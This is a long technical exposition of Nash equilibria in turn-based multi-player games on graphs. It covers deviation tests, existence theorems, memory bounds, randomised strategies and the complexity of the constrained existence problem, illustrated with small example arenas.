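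After some deviations, the other players can no longer affect the play. If player 1 moves to s on the first visit to a, P identifies player 1 as the deviator immediately, but the token can no longer leave s. Player 1 still gains nothing, because the payoff is 1 either way. Similarly, nobody can undo a move to t by player 2, but that move lowers player 2's payoff from 2 to 1.

The same construction works in games with other rules for moving the token. In *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026), the players bid before each move, so a player can deviate by changing either a bid or a move. The proof shows that either change leads to a position from which the others can make the deviator lose.

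### When the payoff exactly equals the value

The construction uses a coalition strategy that holds player i to exactly valᵢ. The coalition only has to hold player i to fᵢ(ρ) or less, so a nearly optimal strategy is enough when fᵢ(ρ) is strictly greater than the relevant values. When they are equal, the coalition needs an optimal strategy.

The following game shows what can go wrong. From x, player 1 moves the token either to A or to z, where it stays forever and player 1 gets 0. Once the token reaches A, player 2 makes all further moves. At each visit to A, player 2 can keep the token there or send it to B, from which it returns to A. If the token goes to A, player 1's payoff is the long-run share of moves that lead to B, taken as a lim inf, if that share is positive, and 1 if it is 0.

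Player 2 can limit player 1's payoff to 1/100 by visiting B once every hundred moves, and to 1/1,000,000 by visiting it less often. The value of x for player 1 is therefore 0, and the play x z z z … satisfies the inequality, since 0 ≥ 0. But whatever player 2 plans to do at A, player 1 gets a positive payoff by going there, so no equilibrium produces x z z z …, even though the payoff is prefix-independent.

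Brice rules out such cases by assuming "steady negotiation", which ensures that the coalition attains the lowest payoff instead of only getting close to it. The assumption is often necessary because equality is common. In the ring, player 1 gets exactly val₁(a) in every play that ends in s, and player 2 gets exactly val₂(b) in a b t t t …. These cases cause no trouble because the coalition has optimal strategies in the ring, as it does in every mean-payoff game on a finite arena.

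### Payoffs that depend on the past

If earlier moves affect the payoff, a value for each vertex may not be enough. We then define valᵢ(h) for each history h as the value of the coalition game that continues from h, with the payoff still calculated for the whole play. The test becomes

fᵢ(ρ) ≥ valᵢ(ρ₀…ρₙ) whenever ρₙ belongs to player i.

Both halves of the proof work as before if the coalition has an optimal strategy after each history where it might need one. However, a play has infinitely many histories, so there may be infinitely many different values to compare.

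With prefix-linear payoffs, a history multiplies the payoff of every continuation by a constant b ≥ 0 and adds a constant a. The same a and b appear on both sides of the inequality. If b is positive, we can cancel them and compare only the payoff of the rest of the play with the value of the current vertex. If b is 0, the rest of the play doesn't affect the payoff, so there is nothing to check.

With a discounted sum, the test must compare what a player can secure from a vertex with the payoff still to come there, not with the total for the whole play. In the discounted version of the ring with λ = 1/2, player 1 can secure 4.5 from a by moving to b. The play a b c a s s s … fails the test, even though it gives player 1 a total of 5.5. On the second visit to a, only 2 is still to come if player 1 leaves for s, and staying on the ring would raise the total to at least 5.25 + 4.5/8 ≈ 5.81.

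For costs that add up along the way, *Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016) gives a version that makes the check one move later. Let h′ be any history that follows ρ for a while and then leaves it through a single move by player i. The condition is

costᵢ(ρ) ≤ costᵢ(h′) + the value of the coalition game after h′.

The right-hand side is the cost player i has accumulated up to and including the deviating move, plus the lowest further cost that player i can guarantee. Checking every such move is equivalent to checking the vertex before it, because player i would choose the move that minimizes this sum.

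### Players who have already reached their target

When each player wants to reach a target as soon as possible, a player who has reached it cannot gain by deviating afterwards. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2019) therefore checks player i only until the token first visits player i's target. At each of player i's vertices ρₙ before that visit, the number of steps left to the target must be at most valᵢ(ρₙ). The inequality is reversed because the players minimise the number of steps.

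In one example with two players, player 1 wants to reach v₃ or v₄, and player 2 wants to reach v₁ or v₄. The token starts at v₀, where player 2 sends it to v₁, three steps away, or v₂, one step away. At v₂, player 1 sends it to v₃, one step away, or v₄, two steps away. The token returns to v₀ from v₁, v₃ and v₄, and the return takes one step from v₁ or v₃.

Player 2 can guarantee a cost of 3 from v₀ by going straight to v₁, and player 1 can guarantee a cost of 1 from v₂ by going to v₃. Here are three plays:

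| Play | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ v₂ v₄ … | 3 | 3 | Fails at v₂: player 1 has 2 steps to go but could have 1 |
| v₀ v₂ v₃ v₀ v₁ … | 2 | 6 | Fails at v₀: player 2 has 6 steps to go but could have 3 |
| v₀ v₁ v₀ v₂ v₃ v₀ v₂ v₃ … | 6 | 3 | Passes |

The play in the last row passes only because of the exemption. By the second visit to v₀, player 2 has already reached v₁, so their cost is fixed at 3. Without the exemption, player 2's cost would be judged from the rest of the play, which never visits v₁ or v₄, and would be infinite.

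The costs of a play are *Pareto-optimal* if no other play lowers one player's cost without raising another's. In this game, only the costs (3, 3) and (2, 6) are Pareto-optimal, and plays with these costs fail the test for equilibrium. So for every equilibrium, some other play would be better for one player and no worse for the other.

### Cooperation that only a threat can support

The test can also show that an equilibrium produces a play even when a particular profile with that outcome is not an equilibrium. In the cost game where player 1 wants to reach C and player 2 wants a low average cost, the positional profile with outcome A B C B C … was not an equilibrium, because player 2 gained by returning to A each time. The play still passes the test because player 2's value at B is 2, which equals player 2's cost in the play, and player 1 can guarantee only an infinite cost from A.

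Brihaye and colleagues describe the equilibrium that produces it. Player 1 moves from A to B as long as player 2 follows the play. Once player 2 has deviated, player 1 always takes the detour through D. If player 2 then returns to A, the average is 2 from then on, so player 2 gains nothing. They note that no positional equilibrium has this outcome.

In a similar game from *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives*, player 1 moves from A to B or D, and player 2 moves from B to A or C. The token returns to A from C and D. Each player's cost is the number of moves until they reach their target, which is C for player 1 and D for player 2. Neither can reach their target without the other's help, so both players' values at A and B are infinite and every play from A passes.

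One such play is A D A B C A B C …, with costs of 4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 goes to D first, and player 2 then moves from B to C. If player 1 instead goes straight to B, hoping to reach C after two moves, player 2 sends the token back to A. Once the token has visited D, moving to C does not change player 2's cost. The play A B A B …, in which neither player reaches their goal, is also an equilibrium outcome.

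### Players who need no check

Sometimes one player, called player 0, is a machine whose strategy a designer chooses, so it will not deviate for its own benefit. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) adapts the test to this situation for games in which players want to reach targets quickly. A play can result from strategies that leave the other players no profitable deviation exactly when it passes the test for each of those players. Player 0 still belongs to the coalition that punishes any of them who deviates.

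The same argument works for prefix-independent payoffs. Suppose that player 3 is the machine in the ring. Plays that go round the ring at least once before ending in t failed only because of player 3, so they now pass. In these plays, player 3 keeps returning the token to a, although this leads to player 3's worst result. Player 3's threat to move to u deters player 2 from staying on the ring when the play is due to leave for t.

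This version of the test shows that a suitable strategy for player 0 exists. If the designer has already fixed player 0's strategy, the values above are no longer the right thresholds, because player 0 may be unable to join in every punishment.

### How the test compares with the folk theorems

Game theorists have similar results for repeated games, in which the players choose their actions simultaneously in each round. They are called *folk theorems* because the original one was widely known in the 1950s before anyone published it. In the simplest version, the players care only about their long-run average payoffs. A list of payoffs, one per player, can then result from an equilibrium if it is a weighted average of the possible results of a single round and gives each player at least the lowest payoff that the others can hold them to.

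The proof has the same structure as the one above. All players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one player departs from it, the others punish that player forever. If a player's payoff is below the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, the player always has a profitable deviation.

On a graph, however, the threshold can depend on where the token is. One number per player is enough in a repeated game because each round starts from the same situation. It would also be enough in a mean-payoff game where the token kept returning to one central vertex, because every vertex would then have the same value for a given player. But on the ring, player 3 can secure 1 from c and only 0 from a, so whether a Nash equilibrium can produce a play depends on the play's route as well as its payoffs.

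The difference arises because moves on a graph can be irreversible. Suppose the game restarted at a after every exit and the players compared their average payoffs per round. They could agree to go round the ring once and leave for t in every round, for average payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. Player 3 could break the agreement by moving to u and get 1 in that round. In all later rounds, player 1 would move to b and player 2 to t, so the token would never reach c again. Player 3's average would still be 0, so the deviation would gain nothing. In the original game, the token stays at u forever, so player 3 keeps the 1 and the others have no later round in which to punish the deviation.

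Irreversible moves also limit which payoffs are possible. If the game restarted after every exit, the players could leave for s and t in alternate rounds and get average payoffs of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. These would meet every threshold on the ring, even player 3's threshold of 1 at c. But no play of the original game produces them, because the token can never return from s or t.

If the players discount the future, the folk theorems usually require them to be patient, so that a long punishment outweighs a quick gain. Likewise, in the discounted version of the ring, the threat of u does not deter player 1 when λ is below about 0.816, so no equilibrium produces the play a s s s ….

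## Does a Nash equilibrium always exist, and how much memory does it need?

The test for equilibrium plays would be no help in a game where every play failed it. Brihaye and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with most of the common payoffs and costs. By their theorem, a game has a Nash equilibrium from every starting vertex if it meets two conditions:

- Each player's cost is prefix-linear, so costᵢ(hρ) = a + b · costᵢ(ρ), where a and b ≥ 0 do not depend on the continuation ρ.
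- The game is coalition-determined, so both sides have optimal strategies in every coalition game.

### A play that always passes

To find a suitable play, the proof has every player i follow an optimal strategy from their own coalition game. Let ρ be the resulting play. From every vertex ρₙ, player i's strategy guarantees at least valᵢ(ρₙ) whatever the others do. Hence ρ passes the test for every player, and the usual punishing strategies make it the outcome of an equilibrium.

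For costs, the argument fits on one line. If player i departs from ρ at the vertex v, after the history hv, and the new play is ρ′, then

costᵢ(ρ) ≤ a + b · valᵢ(v) ≤ costᵢ(ρ′).

The left inequality holds because player i was following an optimal strategy, and the right one holds because the coalition follows an optimal strategy after player i deviates.

In the ring, the cautious moves form the profile (s, t, u). This profile produces the play a s s s … from a but is not an equilibrium. The construction turns it into one by having player 2 move to c once player 1 has deviated. If play starts at b or c, the construction produces b t t t … or c u u u …, respectively.

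None of these equilibria is attractive, since every player could get 3 by circling forever. The theorem guarantees each player only their value. The choice of optimal strategies can also affect the resulting equilibrium. In the cost game where player 1 wants to reach C, player 1 cannot force a visit to C from A, so every strategy is optimal in player 1's coalition game. If player 1 moves directly to B, the equilibrium play is A B C B C …, at a cost of 2 to player 1. If player 1 takes the detour through D first, the play is A D B C B C …, at a cost of 6. This is also an equilibrium, because player 2 would answer a direct move to B by returning to A forever.

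The proof needs an extra step if the optimal strategies use memory. Brihaye and colleagues treat the rest of ρ as the play that the same strategies would produce if the game started at ρₙ. This is true of positional strategies, but a strategy with memory may be optimal from the start and still miss a later opportunity that the other players could have withheld. If the payoff is prefix-independent, the player can fix this by switching to a new optimal strategy whenever the current one guarantees less than the value of the current vertex. Each switch raises the guaranteed payoff to the value of the current vertex, and a finite arena has only finitely many values, so the switching stops. Le Roux and Pauly (2018), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, use a similar construction in a more general setting.

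### Which games the theorem covers

The theorem applies to the cost of reaching a target, the discounted sum, the mean-payoff and the ratio of two running totals. It also applies to every win-or-lose game with prefix-independent Borel objectives, including Büchi, parity and Muller objectives. Reachability and safety also qualify, because Brihaye and colleagues allow b to be 0, and b is 0 once an early visit has settled the result.

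Players in the same game can have different kinds of objective. A player can also combine two kinds, for example by minimising an average cost that becomes infinite if a parity objective fails. Brihaye and colleagues believe they were the first to prove that an equilibrium exists for this combination. Optimal strategies for it may need infinite memory, so here the theorem guarantees an equilibrium but does not guarantee that a finite machine can carry it out.

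Parts of the result are older. Ummels and Wojtczak credit Thuijsman and Raghavan (1998) with proving that turn-based mean-payoff games have equilibria in non-random finite-memory strategies. Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels proved in 2008 that equilibria exist in win-or-lose games with Borel objectives. Brihaye and colleagues added a single argument for all these cases, which reduces existence to facts about two-player games.

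The theorem does not cover energy budgets. Suppose a player's cost is the highest running total of energy used, or infinite if that total ever exceeds 2. After a history that has used 2 units, a continuation that would cost 1 on its own raises the total to 3 and makes the cost infinite. No linear function with finite coefficients a and b maps 1 to infinity, so the cost is not prefix-linear.

### A game with no equilibrium

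A game can lack an equilibrium even if it has only one player. In the earlier game where leaving A on the nth visit costs 1/n and never leaving costs infinity, every strategy has a profitable deviation. A player who plans to leave on the nth visit can lower the cost to 1/(n + 1) by waiting for one more visit, and a player who plans to stay forever can make the cost finite by leaving on any visit.

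This cost is not prefix-linear, but a game can lack an equilibrium even when the cost is prefix-independent. Take the earlier game in which a player keeps the token at A or sends it on round trips to B, and let the player's cost be the long-run share of moves that lead to B, or 1 if that share is 0. The player can bring this cost as close to 0 as they like but never to 0, so every strategy again has a profitable deviation. The problem in both games is that no optimal strategy exists.

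The lack of an optimal strategy is less serious if it affects only the coalition. Main's *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* gives an example on an infinite arena, where the opponent picks any whole number α and sends the token to a vertex α steps from player 1's target. The opponent can make player 1's cost as high as they like, so the value is infinite, but player 1 always reaches the target at a finite cost. The opponent therefore has no optimal strategy. Main nevertheless proves that every game in which the players want to reach targets at the lowest possible cost has an equilibrium, even on an infinite arena.

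### Preferences without numbers

Le Roux and Pauly replace payoffs with rankings, in which a player may be indifferent between some outcomes. They show that the pattern in the 1/n game is, in a precise sense, the only obstacle to existence. Their result concerns *pruned* games, in which we forbid some of the moves after some of the histories. If the function that assigns outcomes to plays is Borel-measurable, these two statements are equivalent:

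- Suppose a sequence of plays converges to a play p, each play leaves p at a vertex of the same player, later than the one before, and that player likes each play better than the last. Then the player likes p better than all of them.
- Every pruned game with finitely many choices after each history has a Nash equilibrium.

The 1/n game violates the first statement, because leaving later is always better but never leaving is worst. In Le Roux and Pauly's version, the player receives n/(n + 1) for leaving on the nth visit and 0 for staying. They note that if leaving on the first visit gives 2 instead, the game has an equilibrium in which the player leaves at once. If we prune that exit, the game again has no equilibrium, which is why the second statement has to cover all the pruned games.

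If a game on a finite arena has only finitely many possible payoffs, and the plays that give each payoff form a Borel set, then no player can have an endless sequence of ever better plays. The first statement therefore holds, and the game has an equilibrium. This proves that an equilibrium exists for the energy budget when the weights are whole numbers, because the only possible costs are 0, 1, 2 and infinity.

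Mean-payoff games can violate the first statement and still have equilibria. Suppose a single player can loop at x for an average of 0, or leave for a part of the arena where every average between 0 and 1 is possible. Leaving and getting 1 is an equilibrium. If we pruned the game so that leaving after n moves yields exactly 1 − 1/n, there would be no equilibrium. A more general theorem by Le Roux and Pauly covers the unpruned game. It depends only on the values each player can guarantee after each history, and a mean-payoff game on a finite arena has finitely many such values.

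### Equilibria up to a small gain

When no exact equilibrium exists, the usual remedy is an *ε-equilibrium*, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In the 1/n game with ε = 0.01, leaving on the hundredth visit is enough, because the player loses 0.01 and waiting longer can recover only part of that.

For every ε > 0, a turn-based game has an ε-equilibrium if the payoffs are bounded and Borel-measurable. *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (2009) credits this theorem to Mertens and Neyman. An earlier version of *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) contains a short proof by rounding. The proof divides the range of payoffs into intervals of width ε and treats all payoffs in the same interval as equal. There are only finitely many intervals, so the rounded game has an exact equilibrium. In the original game, a player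 who deviates from this equilibrium may get a higher payoff within the same interval, but not one in a higher interval, so the gain is at most ε. The argument needs only an upper bound on the payoffs, because each interval then has only finitely many above it.

How much an ε-equilibrium restricts the players depends on the payoff. With a discounted sum, it doesn't restrict what they do late in the game. In the discounted ring with λ = 1/2 and weights of at most 3, a player who first deviates after eleven moves can gain at most 12/2¹¹, or about 0.006, so with ε = 0.01 the players could do anything from that point on. With the mean-payoff, they don't gain this freedom late in the game, because a late deviation can change the average as much as an early one.

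### What the memory is for

Brihaye and colleagues prove that if all the optimal strategies in the coalition games are positional, some equilibrium needs at most |V| + |Π| memory states per player, where |V| is the number of vertices and |Π| the number of players. This condition holds for reachability, parity, mean-payoff and discounted-sum objectives.

The bound comes from the two things a player has to remember. While everyone follows the play ρ, the player needs to know which step comes next. Since ρ results from positional strategies, it is a lasso that visits at most |V| different vertices before it repeats. Once someone deviates, the player only needs to remember whom to punish and can forget the current step in ρ.

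In the ring with the play a s s s …, player 3's machine has five states. Three of them record an edge of the play, and two record the name of another player:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aa | Play has not begun, and the token should be at a |
| as | The token was at a and should now be at s |
| ss | The token was at s and should still be there |
| Player 1 | Player 1 departed first |
| Player 2 | Player 2 departed first |

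The machine starts in state aa, reads a, and moves to state as. If the next vertex is b instead of s, player 1, who owns a, must have deviated, so the machine moves to the state for player 1 and stays there. When the token reaches c, player 3 sends it to u. The machine stores edges rather than single vertices because the edge identifies the player whose move led to the unexpected vertex.

This play does not require memory, since the positional profile (s, c, u) has the same outcome. Player 3 moves from c only to punish another player, so one fixed move is enough. A player needs memory when following the play and punishing require different moves at the same vertex.

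The bound was a large improvement for games in which players want to reach targets quickly. Brihaye and colleagues note that their earlier existence proof for these games gave strategies with memory at least exponential in the size of the game. When the optimal strategies need finite memory, the bound grows to |V| times the product of the sizes of all players' machines, plus the sizes of the machines used for punishment. For ten vertices and three players with four-state machines, the bound is 10 · 4³ + 2 · 4 = 648 states.

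### Bounds that do not depend on the arena

The bound |V| + |Π| applies to the equilibrium that the proof constructs, which every player may dislike. A designer may want an equilibrium in which a particular set of players wins, and this can require memory for other reasons.

Main gives an example with four players, each of whom wants to visit their own target, t₁ to t₄. I will call the other vertices x, y, z and w:

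- At x, where play starts, player 1 moves to y or t₂.
- At y, player 3 moves to x, z or w.
- At z, player 4 moves to y, w or t₁, and the token returns to z from t₁.
- At w, player 1 moves to t₃ or t₄.

Players 1 and 2 can both win through the play x y z t₁ z y x t₂ t₂ …. Player 1 must remember the visit to t₁ to move from x to y the first time and from x to t₂ the second. If the token arrives at w, player 1 must also know who sent it there, and moves to t₄ if it was player 3 and to t₃ if it was player 4. If player 1 always made the same move at w, either player 3 or player 4 would profit by going there.

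Main starts from an arbitrary equilibrium and constructs another in which everyone who won still wins, and in which no one who wants to reach a target cheaply pays more. With n players, the following numbers of memory states are enough:

| Players' objectives | Memory states | With three players |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | n² | 9 |
| Reaching a target at the lowest cost | n² + 2n | 15 |
| Safety | n² + 2n | 15 |
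| Büchi | \|V\| + n² + n | \|V\| + 12 |
| Co-Büchi | \|V\| + 2n | \|V\| + 6 |

So nine states are enough for three players with reachability objectives, regardless of the number of vertices in the arena. The first three bounds also hold on infinite arenas. For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, finite memory is still enough on an infinite arena, but the table's bounds depend on |V|, so they give no finite limit there.

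Main saves memory by letting the players overlook some deviations. The construction cuts the play into a few segments, and each player remembers the current segment and who moved last. If a player moves to the wrong vertex within the segment, the others don't react. This is harmless with reachability objectives because the play, and therefore the segment, never visits a losing player's target. Punishment begins only when a player leaves the segment, and the others know whom to punish because they remember who moved last.

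The same reduction in memory is impossible for Büchi objectives. Main describes two-player games in which every equilibrium where the second player wins needs memory proportional to the size of the arena.

### Random moves instead of memory

A player can sometimes use randomness instead of memory. In the small arena where a player had to visit both sides infinitely often, alternating between them took two memory states. Choosing a side at random each time requires no memory and still visits both sides infinitely often with probability 1.

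Alluwaym and colleagues build equilibria from this idea. They allow reachability objectives, safety objectives and *0-2 Muller objectives*, in which every winning set of recurring vertices stays winning either when we add any vertices to it or when we remove any. This class includes Büchi objectives, co-Büchi objectives and parity objectives with the colours 0, 1 and 2. Every game with such objectives has a memoryless equilibrium, possibly with random moves, that is stable from every vertex. A polynomial-time algorithm finds this equilibrium, in which each player wins with probability 0 or 1.

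The algorithm begins with a region that the token cannot leave and in which every vertex can be reached from every other. If all players there move at random, the token visits every vertex infinitely often, so every player with a target in the region wins, and the others could not win there anyway. For a player who wants to stay safe, random opponents are the worst possible ones. If such a player can still win against them, the algorithm fixes that player's winning moves, which remain winning when the others later restrict their choices.

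The algorithm then works backwards. If a player can move to a settled vertex from which they win, they do so. Otherwise, they discard edges to settled vertices from which they lose, as long as another edge remains. When neither step applies, the remaining edges contain a new closed region, and the algorithm starts again there.

Suppose that in the ring, player 1 wants to reach t, player 2 wants to reach s, and player 3 wants to reach u. The algorithm settles the loops at s, t and u first. Player 3 moves from c to u and wins. Player 2 loses at both t and c, so the algorithm may discard either edge from b. If it keeps the edge to t, player 1 moves to b and wins. If it keeps the edge to c, player 1 loses either way, and either player 2 or player 3 wins, depending on which edge the algorithm keeps at a. All three results are equilibria. None of them needs random moves, and Alluwaym and colleagues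 show that this is always so when the token can never leave a target or an unsafe vertex.

### The six-player circle

An equilibrium that is stable from every vertex sometimes requires random moves. In an example from Alluwaym and colleagues, six players stand in a circle, labelled a to f clockwise, and each can pass the token to either neighbour. A player's neighbourhood is that player and both neighbours. Players a, c and e want the token to leave their neighbourhoods, while b, d and f want it never to leave theirs.

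No positional profile is stable from every vertex. Suppose a, c and e all pass the token clockwise. Then b must pass it back to a, because c would send it on to d, outside b's neighbourhood. For the same reason, d passes it back to c, and f passes it back to e. The token then goes back and forth between a and b, so a loses. But a could win by passing it anticlockwise to f, who would send it on to e. The same argument applies if a, c and e all pass the token anticlockwise.

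Otherwise two of the three pass to the same player. Up to renaming, a and c pass to b, and e passes to f, who must pass back to e. If d passes to c, then e can win by passing to d instead of f. If d passes to e, then either b passes to a, and a can win by passing to f, or b passes to c, and c can win by passing to d. In every case, some player has a profitable deviation from some vertex.

From any single starting vertex, though, the circle has a positional equilibrium. If play starts at a, let both b and f pass the token back to a, so that a cannot win whichever neighbour it chooses. The difficulty is finding one set of moves that is an equilibrium from all six vertices. Random moves achieve this, because if every player passes left or right with probability 1/2 each, the token leaves every neighbourhood with probability 1, and no single player can prevent it.

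With more complicated Muller objectives, even allowing random moves does not guarantee a memoryless equilibrium. In another example from Alluwaym and colleagues, player 1 repeatedly chooses between a and b, and player 2 between c and d. If each sticks to one choice, player 1 wins with the pairs (a, c) and (b, d), and player 2 wins with the other two. If only one player keeps using both choices forever, that player loses and the other wins. If both do, both lose. When the players have no memory, at least one of them loses and could win by switching to a fixed choice, so there is no memoryless equilibrium. An equilibrium with memory does exist, by the theorem of Brihaye and colleagues.

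It remains open whether positional equilibria always exist when all players have reachability objectives, or when all have safety objectives.

### Payoffs at the end points

Unlike the ring, some games with payoffs at end points have no positional equilibrium. *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three players, seven vertices and three end points. It has only 2 · 2 · 4 = 16 positional profiles, and in each of them some player has a profitable deviation. An example from 2014 had four players and 384 profiles. The smaller game has no equilibrium even if the players randomise independently, either once before play begins or again at each visit to a vertex.

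This does not contradict the existence theorem, because that theorem allows strategies with memory. With suitable weights on the loops and the cycle, the game is a mean-payoff game, so it has an equilibrium with at most 7 + 3 = 10 memory states per player.

Positional equilibria do exist in several special cases, including games with two players. Boros and colleagues (2025) show that they also exist in games where each player controls only one vertex, and in games with at most three end points where every player prefers every end point to endless play. They conjecture that the limit of three is unnecessary.

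The proof for players with one vertex each explains why the ring has positional equilibria. A player is marked if they would rather take their own exit than circle forever. If the token can reach a cycle from the start without meeting a marked player, circling there is an equilibrium. All three players in the ring like circling best, so none of them is marked and circling is an equilibrium.

If there is no such cycle, they remove moves of marked players until the relevant part of the graph has no cycles left, and then reason backwards from the end points. Marked players have no incentive to make the removed moves, because those moves would lead to endless play. For example, if player 1's payoff for circling drops from 3 to 1/2, player 1 becomes marked. We then remove the move from a to b, so player 1 leaves for s. Players 2 and 3 prefer s to their own exits, so they pass the token on. The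 result is (s, c, a), which was not an equilibrium under the original payoffs.

### Chance

A Nash equilibrium still exists if some vertices belong to no player and the next edge there is chosen at random. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proves this for turn-based games with win-or-lose objectives such as parity, and corrects an inaccuracy in the earlier proof by Chatterjee and colleagues. The players do not need to randomise. These results depend on the players taking turns, since games with simultaneous moves may have no equilibrium.

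Chance makes memory harder to avoid. Alluwaym and colleagues list earlier examples of games with chance vertices that have no memoryless equilibrium, even if the players may randomise. Some of these games have only reachability objectives with targets that the token can never leave, and others have only safety objectives. Discounted games, by contrast, always have memoryless equilibria if the players may randomise, even when they move simultaneously.

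The contrast is even greater if a particular player has to win. Main's bound of n² states covers every combination of winners in a reachability game without chance. But Ummels and Wojtczak describe a reachability game with chance in which one player can win with probability 1 in an equilibrium only if the players have infinite memory.

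## How hard is it to find an equilibrium with a required result?

For most of the common payoffs, every game has a Nash equilibrium, but an arbitrary one may be of little use to a designer who wants a particular player to win, or as many players as possible. Ummels therefore puts bounds on the payoffs. The *constrained existence problem* is the following question:

Given a game, a starting vertex and bounds xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every player i, is there a Nash equilibrium whose outcome ρ satisfies xᵢ ≤ fᵢ(ρ) ≤ yᵢ for every player i?

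A bound can be infinite, in which case it has no effect. Lower bounds are for finding good equilibria and upper bounds for finding bad ones.

When several programs or agents share a system, bad equilibria show what could go wrong if each pursues its own goal. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool, EVE, that checks whether some or all equilibria of such a system have a given property, although in its model the agents move simultaneously.

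Some constrained questions are still trivial. If the players have reachability objectives and the token can get from any vertex to any other, it can visit all the targets in turn, and a profile in which everybody wins is an equilibrium. Brihaye and colleagues prove in their 2019 paper that an equilibrium in which the token visits every non-empty target also exists when the players want to reach their targets as early as possible.

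### Guess a play, then check it

The test for equilibrium plays lets us search for a play instead of a whole strategy profile. For prefix-independent payoffs, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the coalition games to find valᵢ(v) for each player i and each vertex v that player i owns.
2. Guess a lasso ρ from the starting vertex.
3. Check that each player's payoff lies within the bounds.
4. Check that fᵢ(ρ) ≥ valᵢ(v) at every vertex v of player i on ρ.

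Suppose we want an equilibrium of the ring in which player 3 gets at least 1 and player 2 gets at most 2. The lasso a b c u u u … has payoffs 0, 0 and 1, so it passes step 3, but it fails step 4 because player 1 could secure a payoff of 1 at a. The lasso a s s s … has payoffs 1, 2 and 2 and passes both steps.

"Guess" means that the algorithm may pick the right lasso by luck, so only the checking has to be fast. NP is the class of problems that can be solved this way in polynomial time. The lasso must therefore be short enough to write down in polynomial time. With Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Streett objectives, the result depends only on the set U of vertices visited infinitely often. The token can reach U in at most |V| moves, and a cycle through all of U needs at most |U|² moves. With reachability objectives, we can shorten the lasso by cutting any detour that does not lead to a new target.

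Deciding whether a player can force a win, as in Step 1, is coNP-complete for Streett objectives, but the test only requires evidence that the losers could not have forced a win. Whenever they could not, the coalition has a positional strategy that proves it. Ummels's algorithm guesses these strategies along with the play. Once a coalition strategy is fixed, only one player has choices left, and checking that this player cannot win takes polynomial time.

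For mean-payoff, guessing a lasso is not enough. Suppose one loop gives the two players 1 and 0 per move, another gives them 0 and 1, and the moves between the loops give both players 0. A lasso whose cycle includes both loops repeats the moves between them forever, so the players' averages add up to less than 1. A play that spends k moves at one loop and then k at the other, with k increasing by 1 each time, gives both players an average of 1/2. The algorithm therefore uses linear programming to look for suitable edge frequencies instead of a particular cycle.

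### Why Büchi objectives are easier

If every player has a Büchi objective, no guessing is necessary. Adding vertices to U can turn losers into winners but never the reverse. Each new winner also removes a restriction, because the play no longer has to avoid the vertices from which that player could have forced a win. So Ummels's polynomial-time algorithm starts with the largest possible sets and shrinks them only when it has to:

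1. Delete the targets of all players who are required to lose.
2. Split what remains into maximal regions within which the token can get from any vertex to any other.
3. In each region, list the players who have no target there. If one of them is required to win, discard the region.
4. Otherwise, delete every vertex from which a listed player could force a win. If there are any, return to step 2 with the rest of the region.
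5. If there are none, check whether the token can reach the region from the start without passing such a vertex.

Every return to step 2 removes at least one vertex, so the procedure soon ends. It does not work for co-Büchi objectives, because adding vertices to U can then make more players lose, and there may be no single largest set to start from.

### Two ways to hide a logic puzzle in a game

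To show that a problem is as hard as anything in NP, one usually translates a known hard problem, such as satisfiability, into it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a formula like "(X or Y) and (not X or Y)" true. The parts in brackets are *clauses*, and X, Y, "not X" and "not Y" are *literals*.

For reachability, player 0 moves the token past the formula's variables one at a time, choosing "true" or "false" for each. Each clause has its own player, who owns no vertices and wins if the token reaches a vertex for a choice that makes the clause true. Player 0 wins every play and the clause players never move, so nobody can gain by deviating and every play is an equilibrium outcome. There is a play that everybody wins exactly when the formula can be made true. For safety, the clause players try to avoid the same vertices, and the question is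 whether they all lose in some equilibrium.

Incentives play no part in these games, and the hard problem is finding the path. Ummels's reduction for co-Büchi objectives, by contrast, depends on the threat of deviation. The token moves around a cycle of clauses. At each clause, player 0 picks a literal, and the token moves to a vertex owned by the player for that literal's variable. From there it continues to the next clause, but if the literal is "not X", player X can instead send it to a sink, where it stays. Player 0 wins if the token never enters the sink, and player X wins if the token visits the vertices for the literal X only finitely often.

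This game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins exactly when the formula can be made true:

- Suppose some truth values make the formula true, and player 0 always picks a true literal. If X is false, the token never visits a vertex for X, so player X wins. If X is true, player X may lose, but the token never visits a vertex for "not X", so player X has no chance to use the sink.
- Conversely, take an equilibrium in which player 0 wins, and call X true if the token visits its vertices infinitely often. Player X then loses, so the token can never have visited a vertex for "not X", from which player X could have escaped to the sink and won. Every literal that player 0 picks infinitely often is therefore true. Each clause comes up infinitely often, so it contains such a literal.

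For the formula "X and not X", player 0 has to pick both literals in every round. Player X loses if the token keeps circling, so that player will move it to the sink.

The bounds in this reduction require only that player 0 wins, so the algorithm must find out who else wins. Ummels shows that this uncertainty is the main source of difficulty for parity objectives. If the bounds leave the results of only d players open, an algorithm can try all 2ᵈ combinations, each in polynomial time apart from solving the parity games. The polynomial-time algorithm of Lu and colleagues for mean-payoff games also solves parity games, through the reduction described earlier, so the constrained problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed d, and hence for any fixed number of players. For Streett objectives, however, the problem is NP-hard even with two players. For reachability, the first reduction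 shows that the problem stays hard even when the bounds specify exactly who must win, as long as the number of players can grow.

Here are the results for turn-based games without randomness:

| Objective or payoff | Constrained existence problem |
|---|---|
| Büchi | Polynomial time |
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete |
| Number of moves to a target | NP-complete |
| Co-Büchi, parity, Streett | NP-complete |
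| Mean-payoff | NP-complete |
| Discounted sum | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |
| Energy | Undecidable |

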